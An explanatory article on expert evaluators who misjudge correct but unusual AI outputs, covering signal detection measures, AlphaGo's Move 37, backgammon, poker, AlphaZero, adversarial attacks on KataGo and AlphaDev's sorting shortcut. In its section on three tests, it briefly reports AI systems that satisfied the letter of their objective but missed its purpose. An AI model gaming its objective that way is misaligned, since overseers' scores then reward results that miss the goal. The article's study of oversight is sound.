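# When experts judge correct but unconventional AI answers to be mistakes

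## What counts as an expert misjudging a correct but unusual answer?

Artificial intelligence systems sometimes produce answers that practitioners in a field would rarely or never produce themselves, such as a strange move in a board game or a proof by a route no mathematician would have tried. Such an answer is unconventional, whether or not it is correct. Specialists often call it a mistake, and they are often right, but occasionally the rest of the game or a later experiment shows that the answer was correct. The best-known example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

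An expert evaluator is a person with specialist training who judges whether an AI output is correct or good. The evaluator makes a false rejection by judging a correct answer to be wrong, and a false acceptance by judging a wrong answer to be correct.

Both errors matter because AI developers use people's ratings to check models and to train them. In approval-based training, developers train a model to produce outputs that human evaluators, or a model of those evaluators, rate highly. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple scheme of this kind. A model picks a side of a yes-or-no question and writes a justification, an evaluator states how likely that side is to be correct, and the stated likelihood becomes the model's reward. A false rejection therefore lowers the model's reward for a correct answer. Checking also gets harder as models improve, and research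 on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that humans cannot easily judge unaided. People most want an AI system's help where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, which is also where they are least able to tell whether the help is good. Evaluators can also trust wrong answers. In one of the paper's experiments, participants without specialist knowledge became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

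### The four outcomes

A verdict can be to accept or to reject, and the answer can be correct or wrong, which gives four combinations.

| | The answer is correct | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The expert accepts it** | Sound acceptance | False acceptance |
| **The expert rejects it** | False rejection | Sound rejection |

The columns show the ground truth, which is whether the answer is correct, as settled by something other than the evaluator's opinion. Usually that is outcome evidence from using or testing the answer, such as a game result, a program test, a machine-checked proof or an experiment. Researchers can also establish the ground truth by planting errors, as *EduPanel* (2026) did in a study of an AI judge that rates teaching videos. Experts who checked the AI judge's output missed 56% of the planted errors (the false acceptance rate) and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct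 outputs (the false rejection rate). The first rate is a share of the wrong answers and the second is a share of the correct ones, so neither can be calculated from the other. The correct outputs in that study were not especially unusual, so the 10% is not an estimate of how experts treat unconventional answers.

### Sensitivity and criterion

One expert may reject more correct answers than another for different reasons. They may be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or they may be equally good at it but need less doubt to reject an answer. Psychologists separate these explanations using signal detection theory, a framework for yes-or-no judgements based on noisy evidence.

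Suppose each answer gives the judge an impression of wrongness of some strength. Wrong answers give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap: some correct answers look bad and some wrong ones look fine. The judge sets a cut-off and rejects everything that looks worse than that. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impression from wrong answers and the average impression from correct ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those averages. Let *H* be the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and *F* the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, which is the false rejection rate. If *z* converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve, the estimators in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) are

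$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,].$$

A *c* of zero means the judge leans toward neither accepting nor rejecting. Rejecting is the "yes" response here, so a negative *c* means the judge leans toward rejecting answers, and a positive *c* means the judge leans toward accepting them.

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026), an article for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes two imaginary people who try to recognise faces they have seen before. Judges A and B are based on these two people and keep their numbers, but they check answers instead of faces. Each judge sees 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. Judge C is B's mirror image.

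| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Verdicts that are right | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 16 | 84% | 2.0 | 0 |
| B | 98 | 50 | 74% | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| C | 50 | 2 | 74% | 2.0 | +1.0 |

For B, *z*(0.98) is about 2.05 and *z*(0.50) is 0, so *d′* is about 2 and *c* about −1. All three judges are equally good at telling right from wrong. B nonetheless throws out half of all the correct answers, while C throws out two and lets half of the wrong ones through. An accuracy score would rank B and C as equals and both below A. The same sums on the *EduPanel* rates give a *d′* of about 1.1 and a *c* of about +0.7. Those experts had a middling eye for the AI judge's errors and a clear lean towards letting its output stand. (This is rough, since the rates pool many people.)

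The distinction matters because the two problems have different remedies. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America reported that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) attributes part of this disagreement to radiologists setting different criteria, which better eyesight would not have fixed. The remedy was to read every image with a low bar for suspicion, then reread the suspicious ones with a high bar.

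A more recent experiment, on language models rather than people, found that the criterion shifted while sensitivity stayed roughly constant. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models acted as overseers, accepting or rejecting restaurant recommendations that were either correct or contained one planted error. The overseers could always see the customer review that exposed the error, but the experiment varied the accompanying account of how carefully the recommending model had checked its work. Whether that account was absent or detailed, the overseers caught about 99% of the errors or more, and *d′* stayed between roughly 2.3 and 2.7. But the share of correct recommendations they rejected rose from 39% with no account to 60% with a detailed one, with most of the rise coming from three of the five models. Chen and colleagues estimate that the stricter criterion is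 worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a false rejection. The right criterion depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so a judge of bridge designs and a judge of opening moves in Go can reasonably set different ones.

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that expert intuition is valid when the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback, as *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) recounts. Experts have by definition rarely or never seen an unconventional answer, so they have had little feedback on answers like it. A judge with a sensitivity (*d′*) of 2 on ordinary answers could plausibly have a much lower one on unconventional answers. This is an inference, and only measurement can show whether it holds in a given field.

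Stanislaw and Todorov point out that any *d′* figure is free of the judge's bias only if the judge's impressions of correct and wrong answers both follow normal curves with the same spread. If the spreads differ, a change in the judge's criterion alone will change *d′*.

### Surprise, dislike and a verdict of "wrong"

Retellings of famous cases tend to run together three reactions that an expert can have to an odd answer.

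An expert falsely rejects a correct answer only by stating that it is wrong, for example that the move loses or the proof fails. Surprise does not count, whether it is a commentator's gasp or a remark such as "I would never have thought of that." It is a reaction to an unconventional answer, which the expert may still think brilliant. Dislike does not count either, because an expert who finds an answer ugly, confusing or in poor style may still grant that it works.

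In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an expert has misjudged an answer. When evaluators give a score out of ten instead of a verdict, a 4 for ugliness and a 4 for error look the same in the data. Experts also don't always act on what they say. In *EduPanel*, the experts clearly agreed less with the planted errors than with the correct outputs, yet they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI judge was wrong, against 17% where it was right. Counting stated disagreement would therefore give a different error rate for the same people than counting changed ratings.

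Doubt is also different from rejection. A specialist who says "this hasn't been shown yet" is asking for evidence, and has made no mistake if the answer later proves correct. The overseers in Chen and colleagues' experiment sometimes treated an unproven claim as a wrong one. After the researchers labelled each review with the restaurant it described, about half of the remaining false rejections included the complaint that no review confirmed some requirement. Human doubters do not always make clear whether they are doubting or rejecting an answer, and a later writer can easily turn "I'm not convinced" into "they said it was impossible."

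### Three tests for a genuine case

A story counts as a genuine false rejection if it passes three tests.

The expert's judgement must have been recorded before anyone knew the outcome. Memory is a poor substitute, because the people remembering already know the outcome. Later accounts of AlphaGo's Move 37, for example, differ. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver, who was in Seoul with the AlphaGo team, recalled that Go players thought the program's human operator might have made an error. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) writes that professional commentators thought the move itself was a mistake. *Just what are we doing when we're describing AI?* (Mair, Brooker and colleagues, 2021) examines the layers of commentary that have since built up around the move. Evidence of what people said at the time has to come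 from the recording of the match.

The expert must also have judged something incorrect, and that same thing must later have proved correct. Suppose a mathematician rejects a proof because one step does not follow, and someone else later proves the theorem by another route. The mathematician was still right about the proof. Similarly, if an engineer calls a design impossible to maintain and it then passes its performance tests, the tests don't show that the engineer was wrong about maintenance.

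Finally, independent evidence must have established that the answer was correct. Experts changing their minds is weak evidence, since the machine's reputation may have swayed them. A good result can also be weak evidence, if it does not bear on the disputed answer. After AlphaGo's fifth game against Lee, Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that an early move by the program had looked like a mistake but could have been a creative and effective new one. AlphaGo won, but a strong player can recover from a bad move over 280 moves, so the win does not show whether the move was good. High scores are also weak evidence when the system has learned to exploit the scoring. Many of the anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues collected are about systems that satisfied the letter of their objective but missed its purpose. Experts who judge such solutions to be mistakes are correct, however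 high the solutions scored.

The same tests apply to cases in which the doubters were right. A critic who correctly guessed that an AI discovery would turn out to be wrong, but said so only afterward, gets no credit.

### The selection problem

Even cases that pass every test are weak evidence of how often experts get it wrong. When everyone dismisses an odd answer, people write about it if it turns out to be right, because that makes a good story, but nobody records it if it was simply bad.

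Some invented numbers show how far this can mislead. Take 1,000 unconventional answers, of which 50 are correct, and give them all to judge A from the table above. A rejects 84% of the 950 wrong answers, which is 798, and 16% of the 50 correct ones, which is 8. That makes 806 rejections, 99% of them sound. If writers then retell only the 8, a reader will meet a judge who was mistaken every single time. (How far the rarity of correct odd answers should shape an expert's doubts is a matter for Bayes' theorem.)

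A collection of vindicated answers contains nothing from the right-hand column of the four-cell table. Wixted describes the same mistake in memory research, where experimenters test people only on faces they have already seen. A participant who answers "yes" to all 25 faces scores 100%, but so would someone with no memory who says "yes" to everything. Eight false rejections alone could come from a judge who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, one who can but applies a strict criterion, or a good judge who has seen a great many answers.

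Dharna and colleagues' collection is one of the more careful ones. It has 26 curated anecdotes, most of them new accounts from the scientists involved, and it includes failures as well as successes. They conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. The anecdotes show that it occurs in many subfields, but not how often, because the cases were chosen for being surprising. To measure frequency, researchers would need to fix a set of answers in advance, collect experts' verdicts on all of them, and only then check which were correct.

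## Which moves by game-playing programs did professionals call mistakes?

Most of the famous stories about experts misjudging a machine come from games. Commentators often judge moves during play, before the game's result is known. A win doesn't show that every move was good, so analysts judge a single move by other means, such as a stronger program's evaluation of the position or thousands of simulated games that start from it. In most of the stories, the move surprised professionals or broke a rule of thumb, and few include a professional who flatly called a correct move wrong.

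### What commentators said about Move 37

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more territory than their opponent. Stones on the third line from the edge secure territory along the side, while stones on the fourth line give up some of that security for influence over the centre. In a shoulder hit, a player puts a stone diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it toward the edge. The target is usually on the third line. According to traditional teaching, pressing an opponent along the fourth line gives away too much territory.

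In the second game of the match, on 10 March 2016, Lee Sedol, playing White, placed a stone at Q11, on the fourth line of the right side. AlphaGo answered at P10, a shoulder hit on the fifth line. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* explains that the move seemed to grant White territory instead of limiting it. Ken Regan, a computer scientist who was watching live, at first took it for a beginner's move, because White could firm up the whole right side by replying at Q10. He recalled this in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, which he wrote before the third game.

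AlphaGo had already broken other conventions in that game, and Kierulf (2016) listed some of them the same day in *AlphaGo Don't Care*. At move 13 the program played elsewhere when professionals would have extended along the bottom first, and at move 15 it played a peep (a threat to cut two stones apart) that usually comes much later. Kierulf thought the shoulder hit made the whole plan work.

Michael Redmond, a professional of the top rank, 9-dan, was commentating in English with Chris Garlock, managing editor of the American Go E-Journal. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, Redmond took move 37 for a transmission error and said that P7 would have been more normal. A Go player in the online discussion *What was so great about Move 37* remembers him putting the stone on the demonstration board and then moving it to where he thought it belonged. Cade Metz's *Wired* report that week,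 *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go*, attributed "a very strange move" to Redmond and "I thought it was a mistake" to Garlock. If Metz heard correctly, the second remark, which people most often repeat as the professionals' verdict, came from an editor.

Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, was also in Seoul. He told Metz that it was not a human move, that he had never seen a person play it, and that it was beautiful. Three years later, he wrote in an exhibition text for Google Arts & Culture that the move went against all conventional teaching. He did not call it a mistake in either remark.

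The next day, Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that the shoulder hit "really took me by surprise". He praised the unconventional moves for putting pressure on Lee from the start and called the game exquisite. Lee spent more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes on his reply to the shoulder hit. Spokane Public Radio's *Google AI Computer Takes Second Game From Human Champion* (2016) quotes a Korea Herald report that he left his seat, probably to pull himself together. But Motherboard reported that he said after the game that he had never thought AlphaGo's moves were unreasonable.

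The harshest verdict is third-hand. In emeraldemon's *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread from the day of the game, a poster called Shenoute reported seeing comments about a move that made the world champion Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laugh, and that they supposedly called worthy of a 4- or 5-dan. Shenoute asked whether the move was the shoulder hit at P10, but the replies did not establish this. If someone had recorded Gu Li saying this about P10, it would be a much clearer false rejection than anything Redmond said.

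Evidence from the time makes Move 37 a weak example of professionals calling a program's move a mistake. Redmond's guess about a transmission error wrongly implied that no strong player would choose that point, but he dropped the idea almost at once and never argued that the move lost. Hassabis's retelling ten years later presents a few minutes of confusion as a judgement.

### The 1-in-10,000 figure and the engines' view

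Later writers have often misreported the number DeepMind attached to Move 37. In its summary of the match, Google gave the move "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page now describes it more loosely as a 1 in 10,000 chance of "being used". The figure is an estimate of how likely a human player was to choose that point, not of the chance of winning.

The estimate came from the way AlphaGo chose its moves. One neural network, the policy network, proposed moves after first learning from thousands of expert games. Another, the value network, predicted the winner from a given position. A search then looked ahead along the proposed moves and compared where they led. According to a University of Toronto interview about the match, human-like preferences guided the search at first, but the program could override them if it found moves with better outcomes.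 Redmond, who got his account from the programmers, similarly said that the shoulder hit was at the edge of what the program was considering until the look-ahead made it the top choice.

*AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (AI Sensei, 2019) checked the move with KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. KataGo's preferred line was to make one exchange of stones elsewhere first and then play the same shoulder hit. In *What was so great about Move 37*, KataGo's main developer reported that a recent network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. The evaluation of the position hardly changes over that move and the next two or three. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other moves that were about equally good.

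The jump from 0.01% to 25% is less dramatic than it looks, because the two networks estimate different things. AlphaGo's number reflected what people play, while the number from KataGo's network, which learned mainly from games against itself, reflects what a strong search tends to choose. Still, the 25% undermines a common view that only enormous calculation could have found the move. The developer calls it an intuitive choice. No tactical fight depends on it, and the difficulty is judging whether the resulting shapes will be useful 50 or 100 moves later.

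The engines' evaluations contradict both the first impression that the move was an error and the legend that grew up afterwards. Hassabis calls the move decisive, but Ken Regan's draft cited an expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches after it. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that AlphaGo was confident of victory from about the midpoint, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. Redmond attributed the turn in the game to a few slack moves by Lee. It seems fairest to call the move one of several sound ones.

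### When the commentators were right about AlphaGo

AlphaGo also made some moves in the same match that really were bad. In game four, Lee played a surprising wedge at move 78. Commentators noted that AlphaGo's next move was a mistake, and it lost the game. In game five, Redmond said that move 48 looked like a mistake similar to the one in game four. Hassabis left the question open in his match log, but during the game he had written on Twitter that AlphaGo had made a bad mistake because it did not know a standard tactical technique. Redmond was right to doubt the move, even though AlphaGo won.

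Move 78 is awkward for the experts in another way. Redmond called it "really brilliant", and Google gave it the same 1-in-10,000 chance as Move 37. Modern engines show that it should not have worked, according to Go Magic, and that Black was still comfortably ahead after it. AlphaGo simply failed to find the answer. Two moves with the same improbability therefore turned out very differently under analysis, and professionals admired the unsound one after it had won a game. (As a practical try in a losing position it was excellent, which may be all that Redmond meant.)

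KataGo's developer offers a reason why professionals might be right about some of these moves and wrong about others. Go programs are strongest in smooth positions, where many plausible moves differ only slightly, and weakest in sharp sequences that require exact calculation, where top professionals can still occasionally calculate better than the programs. AlphaGo's errors in games four and five were tactical, while Move 37 was a matter of long-term judgement. An objection that a professional can demonstrate move by move probably deserves more weight than an objection that a shape looks wrong.

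Professionals had the same difficulty when they had more time to think. *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (Garlock, 2016) reported that in September 2016 DeepMind released studies of the match and of three games that AlphaGo had played against itself. Fan Hui wrote them with help from two world-class players, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. White's 20th move in one of the self-play games was so odd that Fan assured readers in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo* that it was not a misprint. He wrote that players sometimes "instinctively reject moves" because the moves clash with their training or because they fear ridicule. After long analysis, the three still could not say for sure that the move was good.

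Gu and Zhou also misjudged a whole position. After 83 moves, they called the game "totally one-sided" in White's favour, but AlphaGo estimated White's winning chances at 51.5%.

Fan maintained his criticism of White's move 126. He could find nothing it gained in return for the territory it gave up, and he wrote that it "must be called a mistake". White won anyway. AlphaGo's estimate of Black's chances went from 56% some moves before 126 to 53% shortly after it, which gives no sign of a serious blunder, though this is the program's evaluation of its own play. Fan was counting points, whereas AlphaGo was trained only to win, so he could be right that the move lost territory even if it did not hurt White's chances of winning.

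### The early 3-3 invasion and the change in professional play

A better example of a mistaken convention is the old advice about invading corners. Players often open with a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from both edges. The opponent can take the corner by playing underneath that stone, at the 3-3 point. Teachers used to warn students against doing this early in a game because the invader gets a small corner while the defender gets a wall of stones facing an open board.

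AlphaGo's successors often invaded early at the 3-3 point. In American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 8* (2017), Redmond introduces a self-play game in which both sides do this and says it happens a lot. He later told the American Go E-Journal that AlphaGo Zero strongly favored the 3-3 points and that its opening techniques had become popular with some young professionals. AlphaGo Zero's play is useful evidence about the invasion because the program learned without any human games, so it could not have inherited a human preference for or against the move. Its victories are weaker evidence, since a program that strong would have won with many openings.

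The doubt here came mostly from tradition. Textbooks and teachers taught a general rule before any program had tested it at that level. After game four of the Lee match, Song Taegon, a 9-dan who commentated in Korean, said that people had begun to rethink moves they previously regarded as bad.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured the wider change in professional Go in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They took more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021 and used a superhuman program to estimate how good each was compared with the alternatives, simulating 58 billion game patterns. The quality of professional play changed little for decades, then rose markedly after AlphaGo appeared. Players also began to make more moves that nobody had made before in the same position, and these novel moves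 were better, on average, than earlier ones.

Shin and colleagues graded players with the same kind of program the players were now studying, so part of the improvement could be imitation of the grader. The programs beat everyone, which makes them a reasonable yardstick, but the study cannot show how much professionals understood of what they copied. KataGo's developer suspects that new opening patterns matter less than people think, because the errors in a human game outweigh a small opening edge. He guesses that players gained more from quick and consistent feedback on their mistakes. An average amateur in the same discussion says some older variations vanished from games at his level even though they did not lose games. He says players had heard the moves were now bad and could not judge for themselves. Amateurs who drop a playable variation for this reason are also rejecting it as a mistake,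 but on a program's authority.

### Slotting and splitting in backgammon

Backgammon had a dispute similar to the 3-3 one about 25 years earlier, and its experts had a more direct way to settle it. Players race 15 checkers round a board according to dice rolls, and a player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start. With an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, players commonly use the larger number to bring a checker down from a stack in midboard, and must then decide how to play the 1.

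For decades most experts slotted, moving a checker from their six point to their five point, where it stood alone. If it survived until their next turn, they could cover it with a second checker and own one of the most valuable points on the board. But the opponent could hit it with 15 of the 36 possible rolls, about 42% of the time. The alternative, splitting, has less risk and less potential gain. It separates the two checkers at the far end of the board, which improves their chances of escaping or gaining a foothold.

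TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, chose to split its back checkers. The neural network started from random play and improved by playing against itself, adjusting its estimate of each position toward the estimate it made a move later. Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) reports that one version lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

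Experts could test the program's choice by rollout. They played out the position after a slot thousands of times with fresh random dice and averaged the results, then did the same for the position after a split. Unlike a match result, a rollout isolates the disputed move, because everything before it is identical. But a program plays both sides of the simulated games, so if it handles one kind of position badly, it will undervalue the opening that leads there. This matters less when stronger programs of different design reach the same answer.

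The rollouts favoured splitting, and leading players changed their openings to match. According to later, stronger programs, splitting keeps a small advantage with 4-1 and 5-1, but splitting and slotting are about equal with 2-1 in an ordinary game, so the experts who slotted a 2-1 were hardly wrong. The rollouts overturned a near-universal habit, but the usual accounts name no professional who called TD-Gammon's split a blunder.

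### Donk bets, overbets and limps in poker

In poker, a player makes a donk bet by calling in one round of betting and then betting first in the next, before the opponent who had been leading can act. The name comes from "donkey", slang for a bad player, and the conventional view was that only bad players did it. Limping, which means entering a hand by calling the minimum bet instead of raising or folding, also has a poor reputation.

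*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, 2019) compares the conventional beliefs that limping and donk betting are mistakes with the play of Pluribus, their program for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Pluribus worked out its basic strategy by playing against copies of itself. It tried limping at first but gradually abandoned it, except in the small blind, where the player has already put in half the minimum bet. This supported the conventional view of limping. But Pluribus made donk bets far more often than professionals do.

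In the main experiment, Pluribus played five professionals at a time over 12 days and 10,000 hands. It won about 48 thousandths of a big blind (the minimum bet) per hand, after a statistical adjustment to remove much of the luck, with a standard error of 25. That is reasonable evidence that the whole strategy was stronger than its opponents', but much weaker evidence that donk bets helped. Pluribus might have won in spite of them, and Brown and Sandholm did not run it against the same professionals without them. Self-play gives some support for donk betting, because the same process that discarded limping kept it.

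Libratus, the pair's earlier program for two players, surprised opponents with overbets, bets larger than the pot and sometimes several times its size. Professionals at the time more often bet a fraction of the pot. An overbet risks a lot to win a little, unless the bettor balances very strong hands with bluffs so well that the opponent cannot profit by always calling or always folding. In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four specialists and won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, a margin far too large for luck. One of the four, Dong Kim, told *Wired* during the match that it felt as if the program could see his cards. His remark describes a frightening opponent and is hard to read as a dismissal of the overbets.

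### Extra workers and early buybacks in video games

There is less evidence from video games. In the strategy game StarCraft II, players build workers to gather minerals, and each additional worker adds less income once there are two per mineral patch. Players usually stopped at about that number, 16 on a normal base, until a second base was ready. DeepMind's AlphaStar built more workers than that. In its January 2019 account of the project, DeepMind listed overfilling a base with workers among the strategies that had emerged as versions of the program competed against one another. The extra workers use up minerals early, but they replace workers killed in raids and can move straight to a new base.

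AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), 5–0 each. Wünsch said the program had shown him strategies he had not thought of before. The victories do not show that building the workers was a good decision, because this version could see every visible part of the map at once and controlled its armies more precisely than people can. Komincz won a later exhibition game against a version that had to move a camera around the map as a person does.

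OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five heroes. When a hero dies, the player can wait for it to return or pay gold to bring it back immediately, which is called a buyback. The player then can't buy back again for several minutes, so human teams tended to save buybacks for decisive late fights. OpenAI Five bought back early and often. *What was so great about Move 37* quotes another departure from custom, giving support heroes a lot of early experience and gold when they usually come last in line. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, with both teams choosing from a restricted set of heroes.

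In retellings of OpenAI Five's matches, commentators scoff at its early buybacks. These accounts are anecdotes unless they identify the commentator, the game and the moment in the broadcast, and the match result could not show whether the buybacks were correct. OpenAI Five also lost to professional teams in August 2018, so whether it was stronger than its critics depends on the date.

### AlphaZero's sacrifices and the grandmasters who studied them

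Chess players had two decades of experience with superhuman programs before DeepMind's AlphaZero, and they were slow to dismiss its moves. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. It gave up pawns, and sometimes pieces, for advantages that might become useful only 20 or 30 moves later, such as an enemy king with no safe square. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan collected many of its games in their book *Game Changer* (2019). Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, welcomed the style in *Science* in 2018 and compared it to his own.

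Some professionals questioned the evidence for AlphaZero's strength, but they never claimed that its sacrifices were unsound. In December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and others complained that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish, which had little memory and a fixed minute for every move. The complaint was fair, and DeepMind ran a longer match with better conditions. In the results, published a year later, AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

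In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) then asked whether people could learn concepts from AlphaZero. They looked for concepts as directions in the network's internal activity, or patterns present when the search favoured one continuation and absent when it favoured a worse one. They kept only concepts that another copy of the network could learn from examples, which showed that they were teachable, and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, which suggested that they were new.

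Four leading grandmasters took part in the next stage. Each first solved puzzles that illustrated the chosen concepts, to give a baseline. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, without any explanation in words, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first ones.

This result is encouraging for teaching experts unconventional answers, but the experiment was small. With four grandmasters and no control group, it cannot show how much of the gain came from the concepts and how much from practice with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. A solution also counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's line, so the score measured agreement with AlphaZero. Still, in the first set of puzzles the grandmasters missed good continuations that they could find more often after a short period of study. Nobody had asked them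 to judge those continuations, and they had not called them wrong.

### Kasparov, Deep Blue and the opposite error

An expert who knows that a machine is strong can also explain away its bad moves. In May 1997 Kasparov won the first game of a six-game match against IBM's Deep Blue. Near the end of that game, in a lost position, Deep Blue made a pointless rook move and then resigned. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, attributed the move to a bug that left the program unable to choose, so it fell back on an arbitrary move.

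Kasparov's team reportedly spent that evening trying to explain the move, and concluded that Deep Blue must have seen so far ahead that it knew every alternative lost. The next day he resigned the second game in a position that analysts soon found he could have drawn, and he went on to lose the match. Silver connects these events and suggests that the bug unsettled him, but this is a reconstruction, and Deep Blue's strong play in the second game would have been unsettling by itself. Ken Regan's statistical analysis of chess games does indicate that Kasparov played about 200 rating points below his usual form in the match.

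Kasparov's reading of the rook move counts as a false acceptance in the four-cell table. He could not independently check the depth he saw in the move, so he relied on the machine's reputation.

### Blunders that amateurs can see

Reputation can mislead in the same way with modern Go programs, including KataGo, which analysts now use to judge Move 37. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

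It did this despite playing Go badly enough that human amateurs could beat it. In its most effective attack, the cyclic attack, it gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small living group, then surrounds the ring from outside. A human player of modest strength can see that the ring is running out of liberties, the adjacent empty points that keep it on the board. KataGo keeps playing elsewhere and rates itself almost certain to win until it can no longer prevent the capture. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's help during play. The attack also worked against other leading Go programs that the attacking program had never trained against.

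In such a game, a spectator who calls KataGo's move a blunder is right even if KataGo evaluates it as good, so an engine can't always serve as ground truth. This gives little support to the first impression that Move 37 was a mistake, because that position contains no ring-shaped group or hidden tactical fight, and KataGo's evaluation matches AlphaGo's. But that match is weaker evidence than it would be if the two programs had different weaknesses. Programs that learn in similar ways can share weaknesses, and the cyclic attack worked on one program after another.

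Attempts to repair the flaw have had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the cyclic trap, training it repeatedly against fresh attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but none withstood a new opponent trained against the improved program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the cyclic one.

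## Which machine-made algorithms and engineering designs looked wrong to specialists?

Algorithms are easier to check than Go moves. Three numbers can arrive in only 13 orders, counting ties, so anyone can test a three-number sorting program on every case. Specialists have therefore argued less about whether such programs are correct than about whether they are the shortest, the fastest or the first. Hardware designs are harder to check, because one that works in a simulator may fail when built.

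### AlphaDev's missing instruction

Software libraries sort long lists by breaking them into short ones, so the routines that sort three, four or five items run extremely often. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how DeepMind's program AlphaDev searched for faster routines by playing a single-player game. On each turn it added one processor instruction to a program, and it earned a reward for correct output and a short running time.

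The best human routines were sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that each put two values in order. For three values A, B and C, the network first orders B and C, then A and C, and finally B and the smaller of A and C. This is what the last two comparisons produce:

| Output position | Standard network | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| First | min(A, B, C) | min(A, B) |
| Second | max(min(A, C), B) | max(min(A, C), B) |
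| Third | max(A, C) | max(A, C) |

In the first row, AlphaDev finds the smallest of three numbers by comparing only A and B. This works because the network's first comparison has already put B and C in order, so B is never larger than C. The row looks like an error to a reader who overlooks that comparison. Given A = 2, B = 3 and C = 1, the formulas would return 2, 3, 2, losing the 1 and repeating the 2. But the first comparison swaps B and C, so the formulas receive A = 2, B = 1 and C = 3 and return 1, 2, 3. Leaving C out saves one instruction, which copied a value from one register to another, and shortens the routine from 18 instructions to 17.

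Mankowitz and colleagues could check this completely. Six items have 4,683 possible orderings and seven have 47,293, but they proved that, for programs of this type, testing every sequence of zeros and ones is enough. That takes 64 tests for six items and 128 for seven.

DeepMind's Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, described the shortcut as something that "looks like a mistake but is actually a shortcut" and compared it to Move 37. They quoted no outside expert who had taken it for a mistake.

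A few days after DeepMind published a sorting shortcut found by its AI system AlphaDev, a programmer briefly took it for a mistake. Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, ran the published fragment on three numbers, got them back in the wrong order and wrote that this looked like a mistake to her. She then read the code that DeepMind had contributed to a public library, where a comment explained that two of the three items must already be in order. She was right that the fragment does not sort three numbers on its own, because another comparison has to come first. She complained that neither the paper nor the blog post had mentioned this. The paper does mention it when explaining the shortcut, but the blog post simply shows min(A, B) replacing min(A, B, C).

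### Shorter and faster than AlphaDev

DeepMind translated its routines for sorting three, four and five items into C++ and submitted them to libc++, the LLVM compiler project's C++ standard library, which millions of people use. The maintainers accepted them, and this was the first change to those routines in over a decade. Mankowitz and colleagues reported that the new code was up to 70% faster on five items and about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000.

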